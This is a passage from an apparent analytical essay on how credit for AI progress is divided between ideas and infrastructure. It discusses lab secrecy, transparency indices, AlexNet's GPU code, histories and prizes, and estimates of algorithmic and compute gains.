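In the same study, 12 per cent of industry-funded papers became highly cited between 2018 and 2022, compared with 4 per cent of papers with other funding and 2 per cent of those with no recorded funding. This may be because companies supported researchers who were already prominent. But if a small group of papers attracts so much attention, a company's decision to publish one method and withhold another can noticeably change what later researchers cite.

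Gnewuch and Ruas also suggest that large companies may be turning to their own publishing channels. Both studies would record a withdrawal if a company replaced a conference paper with a detailed technical report, even though the company may not have become more secretive.

### Valuable companies with no papers

In a July 2026 preprint that has not yet been peer-reviewed, Quentin Loisel, Alejandro Sandoval-Lentisco and John Ioannidis searched for papers and preprints from 317 AI startups that investors had valued at more than $1 billion. Herald Business, a South Korean newspaper, reports that 166 of these companies, or 52 per cent, had never led a paper. In 2025 the whole group led 950 of the world's 919,486 AI papers, about one in a thousand.

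According to the Chinese news report *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), the researchers treated a company as leading a paper if its employee was the first or corresponding author. They did not track blog posts or technical reports. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, told the reporter that startups often prefer these formats because peer review can take months or years. He thinks what matters is whether a company releases enough code, data or model weights for others to check its work and build on it.

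These figures are much weaker evidence about frontier laboratories than they appear. The preprint covers startups, so it leaves out companies such as Google. It also includes firms that may never have trained a large model. A company that builds a product on somebody else's model has no training run to describe, so its silence doesn't show that it is hiding ideas or infrastructure.

Sixteen companies received 92 per cent of the group's citations, and OpenAI received 39 per cent. Because the total includes papers published before GPT-4, OpenAI can still rank as the group's leading contributor to the literature while keeping the details of its main models private. Only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more papers that met the criteria. The GPT-4 contributor list is far longer, so counting lead authors identifies very few of the people who build the company's models.

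As far as the researchers could tell, the companies gained little financially from publishing. The correlation between a company's valuation and its number of papers was 0.017, effectively zero, so investors apparently judged these companies on other grounds.

### What the Transparency Index measures

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have tried to measure disclosure with the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers of large general-purpose models on 100 yes-or-no indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025.

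Much of that fall may come from changes to the index. In 2025 the researchers replaced or tightened many indicators and scored xAI, Midjourney, Alibaba and DeepSeek for the first time, and all four did badly. In a fairer comparison, limited to the nine companies scored in both years, seven scored lower. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Anthropic and Google lost five or six. IBM and Writer improved.

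Cooperation also affects the scores. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74 per cent of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a transparency report in 2024, but only 30 per cent agreed in 2025. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. Some of the decline in scores may therefore be due to companies putting less effort into answering the questions.

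Some companies also began to disclose less. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported using 6 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute and between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of energy. In 2025 it disclosed neither figure, although it still had one of the highest transparency scores. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, and Google published its Gemini 2.5 report so late that British lawmakers took an interest.

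Training data and training compute were among the topics on which companies revealed least, along with how people use the models and what effect they have. Six of the 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon, also scored zero for basic information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture, so the secrecy covers named ideas as well as infrastructure.

The index is also a poor guide to infrastructure work. Nine of its indicators concern compute:

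- compute for the final training run
- compute for the whole project, including experiments
- duration of the final run
- amount and type of hardware
- the company that provided the hardware
- energy use
- carbon emissions
- water use
- how the developer divides compute among its teams

A company could satisfy all nine indicators without mentioning utilisation, failure rates or any software. Separate indicators cover training code and an organisation chart, which come closer to describing infrastructure work. The chart could show how many people work on infrastructure, as contributor lists once did. Even so, the index mostly measures whether a company discloses what resources it used, rather than how its engineers made them work together.

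The Foundation Model Transparency Index, the best-known measure of transparency, can't show how much companies disclosed in 2020. Its first edition appeared in October 2023, seven months after GPT-4, too late to record one of the most important changes in disclosure.

The scores do show a different bias, since the best-documented models are often not the most capable ones. IBM received 95 points out of 100, the highest score in any edition, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic finished in a middle group that averaged 36. A historian who relied on thorough documentation would learn a lot about IBM's methods and might assume that the leading laboratories worked the same way.

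### Compute multipliers

In a January 2025 essay on DeepSeek and export controls, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave some indication of what the leading companies keep private. He wrote that frontier companies regularly discover improvements he called "compute multipliers", most of them small. The term means much the same as compute-equivalent gains.

Outsiders could not name most of these discoveries, which suggests that the companies have kept many of them to themselves. Small improvements can still matter a great deal when their effects multiply. Thirteen improvements worth a factor of 1.2 each would together be worth

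$$1.2^{13} \approx 10.7,$$

more than a single tenfold breakthrough. A history based on famous papers could include the breakthrough and miss all thirteen of the others.

Amodei used the term for both changes to a model's architecture and ways of running it more efficiently on the hardware. Some of the unpublished multipliers must therefore be infrastructure work, but readers can't tell from his essay which ones. His account of steady improvements inside American companies also supported his argument that DeepSeek's low costs continued an existing trend. The account is credible, since he runs one of those companies, but he gave no list of the improvements that anyone else could check.

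### How ideas and infrastructure escape

Some people argue that laboratories can keep infrastructure secret more effectively than ideas because ideas are easier to take to a new job. A researcher who changes jobs may need only a sentence to explain that moving a normalisation step made training more stable, and the new employer can test the claim within days. An infrastructure engineer may remember just as much, but leaves behind the monitoring software, spare machines and experienced colleagues.

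Some infrastructure knowledge also loses its value at a different site. The engineers who traced storage failures on a large cluster to a firmware bug solved a problem that a laboratory with other drives might never encounter. Operators also rely on tacit knowledge, which they acquire through practice and find hard to write down. Someone who has watched a cluster for a year may recognise the early signs of a failing network switch but be unable to state a rule for spotting them.

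Researchers and engineers do move between competing laboratories. Nolan reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracked 20,900 of them at ten companies. Of those who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, by then a co-leader of Google's Gemini project, left for OpenAI.

Infrastructure specialists also change companies. Jeff Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat created much of the software that spreads Google's computing across thousands of machines. In August 2026 they left Google to start the company Discovery Loop, along with two prominent machine learning researchers, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le.

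Zeki's data cannot show which kind of knowledge spreads more easily, because the company groups research scientists with engineers and counts people, not the methods they bring. Its researchers suspect that DeepMind's stricter publication rules made the laboratory less attractive to scientists. If so, the rules may have helped ideas spread by encouraging the people who knew them to leave. But DeepMind staff also mentioned cash offers and stock in rival companies, and the data cannot separate these causes.

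Staff moves may also add little to the published history. A researcher who takes a method from one secretive company to another shares it with a competitor, but the method stays out of the public record until somebody publishes it.

Laboratories that train similar models run into similar problems, and two teams may independently arrive at the same solution. If one of them publishes, historians learn about the idea, although they may credit the wrong team and date the idea too late. Infrastructure teams must also solve many of the same problems. But a team that has found a quick way to restart a failed job may assume that everyone else has one too, and reviewers who look for novelty would give it little reason to write a paper.

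Open models disclose much more about architecture than about training methods. Software needs the number of layers and the form of attention to run a model, so anyone who downloads the model can find them out. The parameters do not show how often the cluster failed or what share of its capacity the team used. They also leave out much about training, including the choice of optimiser and the data.

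The Transparency Index scores are consistent with this. Stanford CRFM reports that the five developers with open models outscored the eight with closed ones in every broad area. But DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose models are available to everyone, scored only 32 and 26.

Infrastructure work also spreads through suppliers. Most laboratories buy or rent machines from a small number of companies and use some of the same software. When Nvidia improves its NCCL library, customers benefit without reading a paper or hiring anyone. This weakens the claim that infrastructure stays inside the laboratory that built it, but it adds little to the historical record, because users rarely need to know what Nvidia changed.

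Researchers have data on where staff go and what developers disclose, but the studies described here do not measure how often laboratories rediscover each other's methods or how much a new employee can reproduce. The comparison between ideas and infrastructure still rests mainly on reasoning about how each kind of work is done.

### Why companies give infrastructure away

Companies also choose what to protect, and they have good reason to protect ideas most carefully. Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas, one of the outside researchers 许 quotes, observes that a drug company can publish a discovery and still rely on a patent, whereas AI companies often gain little by disclosing an advance. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta, another of those researchers, calls the transformer a classic warning, because Google patented aspects of the technology but nobody pays Google to use it.

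Releasing a detailed account of infrastructure is less dangerous than releasing an idea, because a competitor that reads how to keep 100,000 GPUs working still has to obtain them. Outside engineers who read the account may also find bugs, write improvements or apply for jobs. On this reasoning, companies should be most secretive about ideas, because ideas are easy to copy.

Meta's OPT-175B logbook, DeepSeek's GPU code and the published failure rates from the 32,000-GPU job all fit that prediction. OpenAI, by contrast, refused to give even the size of GPT-4. Readers can therefore learn more about how one team recovers from broken machines than about how GPT-4 was designed.

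These cases do not prove that laboratories are more open about infrastructure than about ideas. DeepSeek has also described its model designs in detail, and many companies have released neither ideas nor infrastructure. Published code may also come without the procedures and experience needed to run it on a large cluster, so an outsider with all of a laboratory's released code could still be unable to finish a training run that the laboratory's staff would consider routine.

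OpenAI's disclosure history points towards a modest version of the secrecy argument. Before 2020, the paper on a leading model described many of the ideas behind it but very little about how the cluster was run. OpenAI then stopped publishing most of the technical details about the model as well. The recent loss is therefore easier to see in the publication of ideas. Companies already published little about infrastructure, and that is still true at many of them, though a few now publish more.

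A better test would compare how long ideas and infrastructure work take to become public. Researchers could interview former employees about methods that have since been made public, half of them changes to models and half improvements to training systems. They would record when a laboratory first used each method and when anyone first described it in public. If infrastructure took three years to appear and ideas took one, laboratories would be keeping infrastructure secret for longer. The sample would still include only methods that were public by the time of the interviews, so it would underestimate the delay for whichever kind companies kept secret more successfully.

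## How histories, prizes and participants explain past progress

Secrecy makes historians depend more on what people remember and what institutions choose to honour. For AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, historians can check such accounts against the paper and code its creators published. Many histories date the current AI boom from AlexNet, but they differ on how much of its success came from new ideas and how much from a program one graduate student had written for graphics chips.

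### What Krizhevsky's GPU code did

AlexNet is a convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them and adds up the results. A filter in AlexNet's first layer covers 11 × 11 pixels in three colours, so each output takes 363 multiplications. The layer has 253,440 outputs, so it performs about 92 million multiplications per image. Training went through 1.2 million images about 90 times. A layer's outputs do not depend on one another, so a GPU can calculate many of them at once.

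Alex Krizhevsky, a student at the University of Toronto, had already written a program for this called cuda-convnet, which used CUDA, Nvidia's system for running general programs on GPUs. He had tried it on a much smaller set of images. Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, a Computer History Museum article, recounts what followed. In 2011 Ilya Sutskever, a fellow student, persuaded Krizhevsky to train a network on ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs, with their professor Geoffrey Hinton as principal investigator. Krizhevsky extended the program to use more than one GPU and ran it on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house.

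Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton mention their GPU program in the abstract of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* and list it among their contributions, ahead of the network's new features. They say that the network's size was limited mainly by GPU memory and by how long they were willing to train it. The memory limit also shaped the architecture. Each of their two GPUs had three gigabytes, too little for the whole network, so they put half of the filters on each and let the two exchange data only at certain layers. The third layer received data from both GPUs, for example, while each half of the fourth received data only from its own GPU.

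Krizhevsky and colleagues also ranked the network's unusual features by importance, putting the rectified linear unit (ReLU) first. This function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, let a small test network learn six times as fast as one with an older function. Training on two GPUs came second, ahead of a new normalisation scheme and a change to how the network summarised neighbouring outputs.

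The AlexNet researchers measured the benefit of the second GPU by training a smaller network on one GPU, with half as many filters in most layers. The larger network's top-5 error was 1.2 percentage points lower. Top-5 error is the share of images whose correct label is not among the model's five best guesses. On the same 2010 contest data, AlexNet's error was 17.0 per cent, against 25.7 per cent for the best earlier published method. The extra size therefore explains about a seventh of the 8.7-point lead, or slightly more, since the researchers note that the comparison favoured the smaller network.

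No such figure exists for the GPU program as a whole. As with most infrastructure, its direct contribution was speed. Hsu writes that Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting the network and retraining it. One training run took five to six days, so a single computer could complete at most 60 or 70 in that time. Dean (2022), in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, cites a 2004 experiment in which a GPU sped up a neural network nearly twentyfold. If Krizhevsky's program had been 20 times slower, he would have had time for about three runs, so much of the tuning that made AlexNet good depended on fast code.

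In the 2012 ImageNet contest, the winning team's top-5 error was 15.3 per cent and the runner-up's was 26.2 per cent. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, but a single network, with an error of about 18.2 per cent, would also have won comfortably.

### The networks that came before

Other researchers trained neural networks on GPUs before Krizhevsky did. Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung experimented with neural networks on GPUs in 2004, and others trained convolutional networks on them in 2006. In 2008, Rajat Raina and colleagues reported speed-ups of up to 72.6 times for some learning methods.

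In 2010 Dan Cireşan, who worked in Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland, used a GPU to train an ordinary deep network to read handwritten digits. Its error rate was 0.35 per cent, half that of the previous best network of this kind, according to Schmidhuber's *My First Deep Learning System of 1991* (2013). Cireşan's team skipped unsupervised pre-training, a separate stage of learning from unlabelled data that many researchers had believed a deep network needed first. More computing had at least partly met what had seemed to be a need for a better method. The team also trained on distorted copies of the digits, a known technique that gives a network more examples, so the GPU was not solely responsible for the result.

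Cireşan and his colleagues then built DanNet, a convolutional network trained on GPUs, which won four image-recognition contests in a row. When Krizhevsky and colleagues first described their own network, they cited DanNet and compared its layout with how they had split theirs between two GPUs.

Later accounts disagree about how much DanNet mattered. Hsu calls it a milestone but says its victories were on smaller datasets and did not change the field of computer vision. Schmidhuber's *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022) presents AlexNet as a similar network that arrived later. Hsu places all four of DanNet's victories in 2011, but Schmidhuber places two of them in 2012, the last only 20 days before the ImageNet deadline. By Schmidhuber's dates, DanNet was AlexNet's rival at the time as well as its forerunner.

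Since both teams had fast GPU code, the code cannot explain why only one of the two networks became famous. ImageNet is a better explanation. Fei-Fei Li began the project in 2006, and she and her students eventually paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to label the pictures. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a journalistic history, says that Li continued for more than two years despite discouragement and a strained budget, and that AlexNet would not have succeeded without her dataset. Building a dataset is infrastructure work by the definition used here, so a history that credited the GPU code instead of the network would still leave out most of that work.

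### Three histories of the same period

Hsu, Dean and Schmidhuber all describe how deep learning became practical, but each organises the story around something different.

| History | Main subject | Early GPU training it dates | Examples of software it names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidhuber | Who published each idea first | Jung and Oh, 2004 | PyTorch, TensorFlow |
| Dean | Hardware and software | Oh and Jung, 2004; Raina, 2008 | Torch, Theano, DistBelief, TensorFlow, PyTorch, JAX |
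| Hsu | How three people made AlexNet | DanNet, 2011 | CUDA, cuda-convnet |

Much of Schmidhuber's history, which has 97 pages and more than 600 references, is about who published ideas first. He credits Seppo Linnainmaa with publishing backpropagation (working backwards from errors to parameters) in 1970, and Kunihiko Fukushima with the basic convolutional design in 1979. He accuses several later researchers of republishing such ideas without credit. Hsu begins later, with two 1986 papers by Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams, though he says they "rediscovered" backpropagation.

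Most arguments about credit in machine learning are about who published an idea first. *Five Months in Munich*, by akmaier, responds to Schmidhuber's claim that he published a first kind of transformer in 1991, 26 years before the paper that made the name famous. In the subtitle, akmaier asks readers to revisit 1991 without "erasing the decades that made it scale". Priority disputes may be so common because people can settle them, or at least pursue them, with dated documents, such as the paper in which an equation first appeared. To argue that a faster program made the equation useful, someone has to show what would have happened without the program.

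Schmidhuber titles one section "It's the Hardware, Stupid!" and says that the recent successes would have been impossible without faster computers. He estimates that computing has become ten times cheaper every five years since 1941. But this section, too, is largely a list of inventors, including Konrad Zuse, who built an early programmable computer. Schmidhuber says that putting AI on modern hardware and delivering it to billions of people took "lots of software engineering", but that he has no room to list all the algorithms behind it.

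He has also changed his account of DanNet. In the December 2025 revision, titled *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks*, he concedes that DanNet's success was "mostly about engineering & scaling up" insights from the previous millennium. The equivalent passage in the December 2022 version does not say this. The concession is more credible because it concerns his own laboratory's achievement. It also fits his larger argument that the essential ideas were already old by 2011 and that he had published several of them.

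Dean's version comes closest to a history of infrastructure. For his undergraduate thesis in 1990, he trained neural networks on many processors at once, hoping 64 would be enough to make them useful. He now thinks they needed about a million times more computing power, which arrived around 2008. He also describes chips designed for neural networks and says the importance of open-source tools such as TensorFlow and PyTorch "cannot be overstated".

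He was a senior Google executive when he wrote this, and Google had built several of the systems he praises, so he had as clear an interest in crediting infrastructure as Schmidhuber has in crediting early ideas. He also tends to credit products and companies rather than the people who did the work. He writes that Google developed TensorFlow and that people have downloaded it more than 50 million times, but the main text does not name the people who wrote it.

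Historians of infrastructure also have to choose which systems to praise. Dean presents DistBelief, Google's software for spreading one network across many machines, as an early success because researchers used it to train a network that learned to recognise cats without labels. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the same experiment to show how poorly ordinary processors suited the task. The experiment used 16,000 processor cores, and by her account another team solved the same task a year later with two cores and four GPUs.

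The museum released the AlexNet code in March 2025. Hsu had first asked Krizhevsky about it in 2020, and the museum then spent five years working with Google, which had bought the three researchers' company and owned the rights. The team had already put cuda-convnet online in 2012, but the museum preserved the specific version that produced the famous result. Hsu notes that many of the programs called AlexNet on the code-sharing site GitHub are recreations based on the paper. This supports those who credit the idea, since other programmers could rebuild the network from a description, although they did so later, with better tools and faster chips than Krizhevsky had.

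In the Computer History Museum's *CHM Makes AlexNet Source Code Available to the Public* (2025), Dean said the code "underlies the landmark paper". Even on the day the code was released, the paper was the reason for preserving it.

### What prizes reward

Prize committees have to name a few people. The Nobel Prize in Physics can go to at most three, so a committee that wanted to honour an achievement by hundreds of engineers would have to choose among them or honour a different achievement.

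The 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, went to Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. The citation mentions both conceptual and engineering breakthroughs, but all three are best known for research on neural networks rather than for building the systems that run them. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics went to Hinton and John Hopfield for foundational discoveries and inventions in the same field. The Nobel committee emphasised Hinton's 1980s work on the Boltzmann machine, an early network based on statistical physics.

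Other institutions have since linked the Nobel to a different achievement. The University of Toronto's *Neural net behind Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize to be preserved* says that AlexNet "led to a Nobel Prize". AlexNet helped make neural networks important enough for such an award, but the committee singled out a different discovery. A reader who relied on the university's announcement would therefore connect the prize with a system that owed a great deal to GPU programming, rather than with the theory in the committee's citation.

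Hinton described the division of labour more bluntly, telling the museum that Sutskever had thought they should do it, "Alex made it work, and I got the Nobel Prize". This was a generous joke, but it agrees with Hsu's account of who did what.

Infrastructure has won major prizes too. The 2021 Turing Award went to Jack Dongarra for numerical methods and software libraries that let scientific programs keep up with faster computers over four decades. Neural networks depend on the same kind of linear algebra that these libraries perform. But the award was for high-performance computing in general, so someone looking only for machine learning prizes would probably miss it.

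The 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering recognized hardware and data as well as ideas. Bengio, Hinton, Hopfield and LeCun shared it with Jensen Huang and Bill Dally of Nvidia, who won for hardware, and Li, who won for data. An engineering prize is the most likely to recognize such work, yet even here those three winners were a chief executive, a chief scientist and a professor, and none of them won for operating clusters or writing training software.

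Krizhevsky received none of these four awards, although the network is named after him. Four awards are too few to measure a bias, and each had its own purpose, but they suggest that infrastructure gets recognition most easily when it has an identifiable leader and its own name.

### Ideas that suit the machines

The histories and prizes discussed so far mostly treat infrastructure as help for ideas that someone has already had. Hooker argues that infrastructure's influence begins earlier. She uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

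Neural networks are Sara Hooker's main example in "The Hardware Lottery". Researchers had backpropagation and convolutional networks by the 1980s, but deep networks won wide acceptance only about three decades later. Ordinary processors moved data to and from memory through a single channel and handled instructions largely one after another, which made large matrix multiplications slow. Engineers built specialised machines in the 1980s and 1990s, but many of these suited programs based on logic, and the promising chips for neural networks were too expensive to keep improving without a mass market. Video games eventually created that market for GPUs, which also happened to suit neural networks.

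Software had a similar effect. Until the mid-1990s, AI students usually had to learn LISP or Prolog, which are good at expressing logical rules but awkward for neural networks. This helped rule-based AI, the rival approach in which programmers wrote down knowledge as explicit rules. A history that explained the long popularity of rule-based AI only by the quality of its arguments would leave out its better tools.

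Hooker sometimes overstates her case. She writes that training networks with several layers on ordinary processors "simply wasn't possible", but Schmidhuber describes an eight-layer network from 1971. Slow hardware did make such networks small, expensive and unconvincing, which is enough to support her argument.

Barham and Isard's *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019) describes how the problem can continue even after neural networks became dominant. Chip designers and compiler writers heavily optimize the kernels for a few large, standard operations. These kernels are hard to adapt, so a researcher who needs an unusual operation must accept slow code or write a new kernel. Barham and Isard complain that systems researchers keep improving performance on five-year-old benchmarks and gradually make new ideas harder to explore.

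Hooker retells the example of the capsule network, an image-recognition design meant to correct weaknesses in convolutional networks, such as their difficulty with rotated objects. Its unusual operations run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and Google's specialised chips. A team that tried it on those chips might conclude the idea was bad. Each success for convolutional networks also gives hardware companies another reason to optimise for them.

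A winning idea gets some of the credit due to the people who made its operations fast. When an idea loses, it is blamed even though part of the problem was that it lacked such people. For example, a re-run of product key memory showed that the method was useful but had looked impractical because its implementation was slow.

But a slow implementation does not show that an idea was good. Capsule networks might have failed even with excellent kernels, and Hooker acknowledges how hard it is to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. To find out, researchers would have to write fast code for the losing method and compare it with the winning one at equal training time, which is a lot of work for an idea most people have abandoned.

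"Lottery" also suggests luck, but for some winners, understanding the hardware was part of having the idea. Krizhevsky and colleagues divided AlexNet to fit the two GPUs they had, and "Attention Is All You Need" notes that the transformer's form of attention can use fast code for matrix multiplication. The word "lottery" fits Fukushima better, since in 1979 he could hardly have planned for chips that would be sold to game players decades later.

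### What participants remember

People who were present know things that no document contains, but they also know how events turned out. Hsu writes that by 2012 "the time was ripe" for AlexNet, but few people in computer vision acted as if they believed this at the time.

Statements made before the outcome was known are safer evidence than those made afterward. In the 2012 paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues predicted that their results would improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". This is strong evidence that they saw infrastructure as the main constraint. They also expected unsupervised pre-training to help, but it mattered much less for image recognition over the next few years. A historian who quoted only the first prediction would make them look more far-sighted than they were.

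Engineers now tell more of these stories themselves. In the discussion of GPT-4.5's training that Weights & Biases summarised, which OpenAI recorded and released in April 2025, Altman questioned three of the people who had built the model. They spoke only weeks after the model's release, so their memories were probably fresh. But OpenAI chose the speakers, and a company has good reason to talk about how difficult its models were to train if it wants customers and investors to believe they are hard to copy.

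In 2024, Epoch AI, a research organisation, interviewed AI researchers about their everyday work to judge how much of it AI might automate. Questions about current tasks leave less room for hindsight than questions about past triumphs. But while researchers can say how much of the week they spend writing and debugging code, they can't yet say which of that work will matter.

Selection bias is harder to correct than memory or self-interest. Historians have studied the ideas that succeeded and forgotten similar ones that failed, which makes inventors look more decisive than they were. Stories about engineering have the same flaw. People remember cuda-convnet because AlexNet won. If the network had finished second, the same code would be as little known as the GPU programs of 2006, and nobody would have spent five years arranging its release. Audiences hear from teams that finished an enormous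 training run, but rarely from teams that wrote equally ingenious software for a model their company cancelled.

Historians who try to include every necessary contribution face the opposite problem. AlexNet also needed the people who put photographs on the web, the gig workers who labelled them and the game players who paid for better graphics cards. Without any one of these groups, it might have come later or not at all, but that does not make their contributions equal. To compare them, a historian has to estimate how long the project would have waited for a substitute. Cireşan's team had already written adequate GPU code, and another student might have done so within months, whereas few people seemed willing to spend years building ImageNet. On that reasoning, the dataset may have the strongest claim to more credit in the story of AlexNet, rather than the GPU program that engineers most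 like to recall.

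## How accounts of progress divide the credit

Histories and prizes cover only the contributions that somebody singled out. A statistical account can avoid this by measuring how much hundreds of models improved and estimating how much each cause contributed, whether or not anyone remembers it. But an analyst first has to decide which causes to consider, and most statistical accounts of language models consider only two, computing power and algorithms.

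### Where infrastructure fits in the formula

The usual formula is

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{training compute} \times \text{algorithmic efficiency}.$$

Effective compute is the amount of compute that an older method would have needed to match a model's performance. If a new method needs half as much compute as the old one for the same result, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Training compute is itself a product:

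$$\text{training compute} = \text{chips} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{time} \times \text{utilisation}.$$

Infrastructure has no term of its own in either equation, but it affects several of the terms. Faster kernels and networks raise utilisation, and quick recovery from failures leaves more time for useful work. Good cluster software lets a team use more chips in one run. Data pipelines affect algorithmic efficiency, because a model trained on better text can often reach the same performance with less compute.

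Suppose a laboratory runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. The cluster would perform 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at full capacity, but at 20 per cent utilisation it performs 1.6 × 10²⁵. Engineers then raise utilisation to 40 per cent, so a second 90-day run performs 3.1 × 10²⁵. The laboratory uses the extra operations to train a model of the same design, with 200 billion parameters, on 26 trillion tokens instead of 13 trillion. The second model is better, and infrastructure work made the improvement possible.

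Suppose two training runs use the same number of chips for the same length of time, but the second achieves twice the utilisation. An outside analyst who knows the number of parameters, $N$, and tokens, $D$, can estimate training compute with the standard rule $C \approx 6ND$, and finds that compute doubled. This analyst records no algorithmic progress. Another analyst knows only the number of chips and the length of each run, and assumes 30 per cent utilisation for both, which gives 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP each time. The second model performs better with apparently the same compute, so this analyst concludes that algorithms became twice as efficient. A historian who works from papers may record nothing, because the method did not change and nobody wrote a paper about the higher utilisation.

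The laboratory could instead have used its better software to finish the original run in 45 days. The analyst who counts parameters and tokens would have seen no change, although the model took half as long to train.

Infrastructure work can also be essential without changing any number in the formula. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, imagines a company that buys more chips and sees utilisation fall from 60 to 40 per cent, because moving data between chips is harder in the larger cluster. Its engineers then bring utilisation back to 60 per cent. Someone comparing the company before and after will see only more chips at the same utilisation and give the engineers no credit, although the cluster would have lost a third of its useful output without their work.

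Byrnes also warns of the opposite mistake, counting the same work twice. This happens if the company describes the recovery as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and an analyst multiplies that gain by the growth in compute. Laboratories' utilisation figures would help prevent both errors, but few laboratories publish them.

Byrnes, who says he has no experience training language models, makes a reasonable argument for limiting infrastructure's share. Utilisation cannot exceed 100 per cent, so a laboratory that starts at 20 per cent can gain at most a factor of five. But this ceiling applies only to utilisation, not to the number of chips that good infrastructure lets a team use together.

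### Compute and algorithms since 2012

Most later work starts from an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for more than 400 language models from about 200 papers, and tested 25 models themselves. About 231 models had the details they needed: a perplexity score on a standard text, a publication date, the number of parameters and the amount of training data. They then fitted a formula for the loss, which in its preferred form is essentially

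$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-a(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-b(Y-Y_0)}.$$

The first term is the error from having too few parameters, and the second is the error from having too little data. Both shrink as the year $Y$ advances, at rates $a$ and $b$. If a 2020 model has a lower loss than a 2015 model with the same number of parameters and amount of data, the formula counts the difference as algorithmic progress. That includes everything else that improved over time, such as the quality of the data.

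Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a fixed performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. In the version they published at NeurIPS, the 90 per cent interval is 2 to 22 months. At the central rate, algorithms would have become about 22,000 times more efficient from 2014 to 2023. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, so it accounts for 58 per cent of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. The 22,000 figure is an extrapolation, and no comparison in the dataset shows a gain of even 10,000 times.

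They also divided the credit with Shapley values, a method from game theory. The analyst adds the causes in every possible order, measures how much each one improves the prediction when it is added, and averages its contributions across the orders. By this measure, compute scaling produced 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement and algorithms 5 to 40 per cent. Between an early transformer from 2018 and GPT-3, for example, larger models and more data account for 93 per cent.

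Ho and colleagues put the transformer's compute-equivalent gain at 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 46. On a logarithmic scale, that is about a fifth of the gain from algorithms and about 8 per cent of the growth in effective compute. They add that this may understate the transformer's contribution if the architecture also made it easier to use more compute.

The compute share, which makes these results seem to favour infrastructure over ideas, combines several things. Ho and colleagues mention software frameworks and FlashAttention when they describe algorithmic improvements, but their formula cannot count the speed gains from either as algorithmic progress. If a faster kernel lets a team train a larger model, the extra parameters count as scaling. The 60 to 95 per cent therefore includes better chips, the money that bought them and the engineering that kept them in use, and the data cannot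 separate the three.

### The case for two named ideas

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain. The current version begins with ablations on a transformer of 3.6 million parameters. Moving the normalisation step earlier improved efficiency by a factor of 1.87, while changing its type improved it by only 1.09. Replacing a simple optimiser with AdamW gave a factor of 1.67, a newer way of representing word positions 1.44, the SwiGLU function 1.17, and different learning-rate schedules less than 1.05.

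When the team reversed four of the changes together, efficiency fell by a factor of only 1.33, whereas multiplying the separate results predicts 3.55. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which may run worse than the original Model T because its other parts do not suit the engine. An ablation that swaps one component at a time can therefore overstate each component's contribution.

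All the tested changes together, including the move from LSTMs to transformers, were worth a factor of 7.9 at this small scale. Published estimates for other innovations brought the total to about 76, still nowhere near 22,000. The team therefore looked for innovations whose benefits grow with scale. It trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and fitted

$$L - 1.9 = A\,C^{-\alpha},$$

where 1.9 is the loss that no amount of compute can remove. The exponent $\alpha$ was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers. The difference looks small, but by these exponents a transformer needs about 1,700 times as much compute to halve its remaining error, while an LSTM needs about 31,000 times as much.

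A version of the transformer without the later refinements had an exponent of 0.089, so most of the difference came from the original design. The gap between LSTMs and transformers widened from 7.9 to 29 within the range the team tested.

The other innovation that depends on scale is a change in how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any extra compute into larger models. The 2022 "Chinchilla" paper found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit of this change from the published equations, assuming that developers had been following the older advice.

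They then extended the results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7 | 16% |
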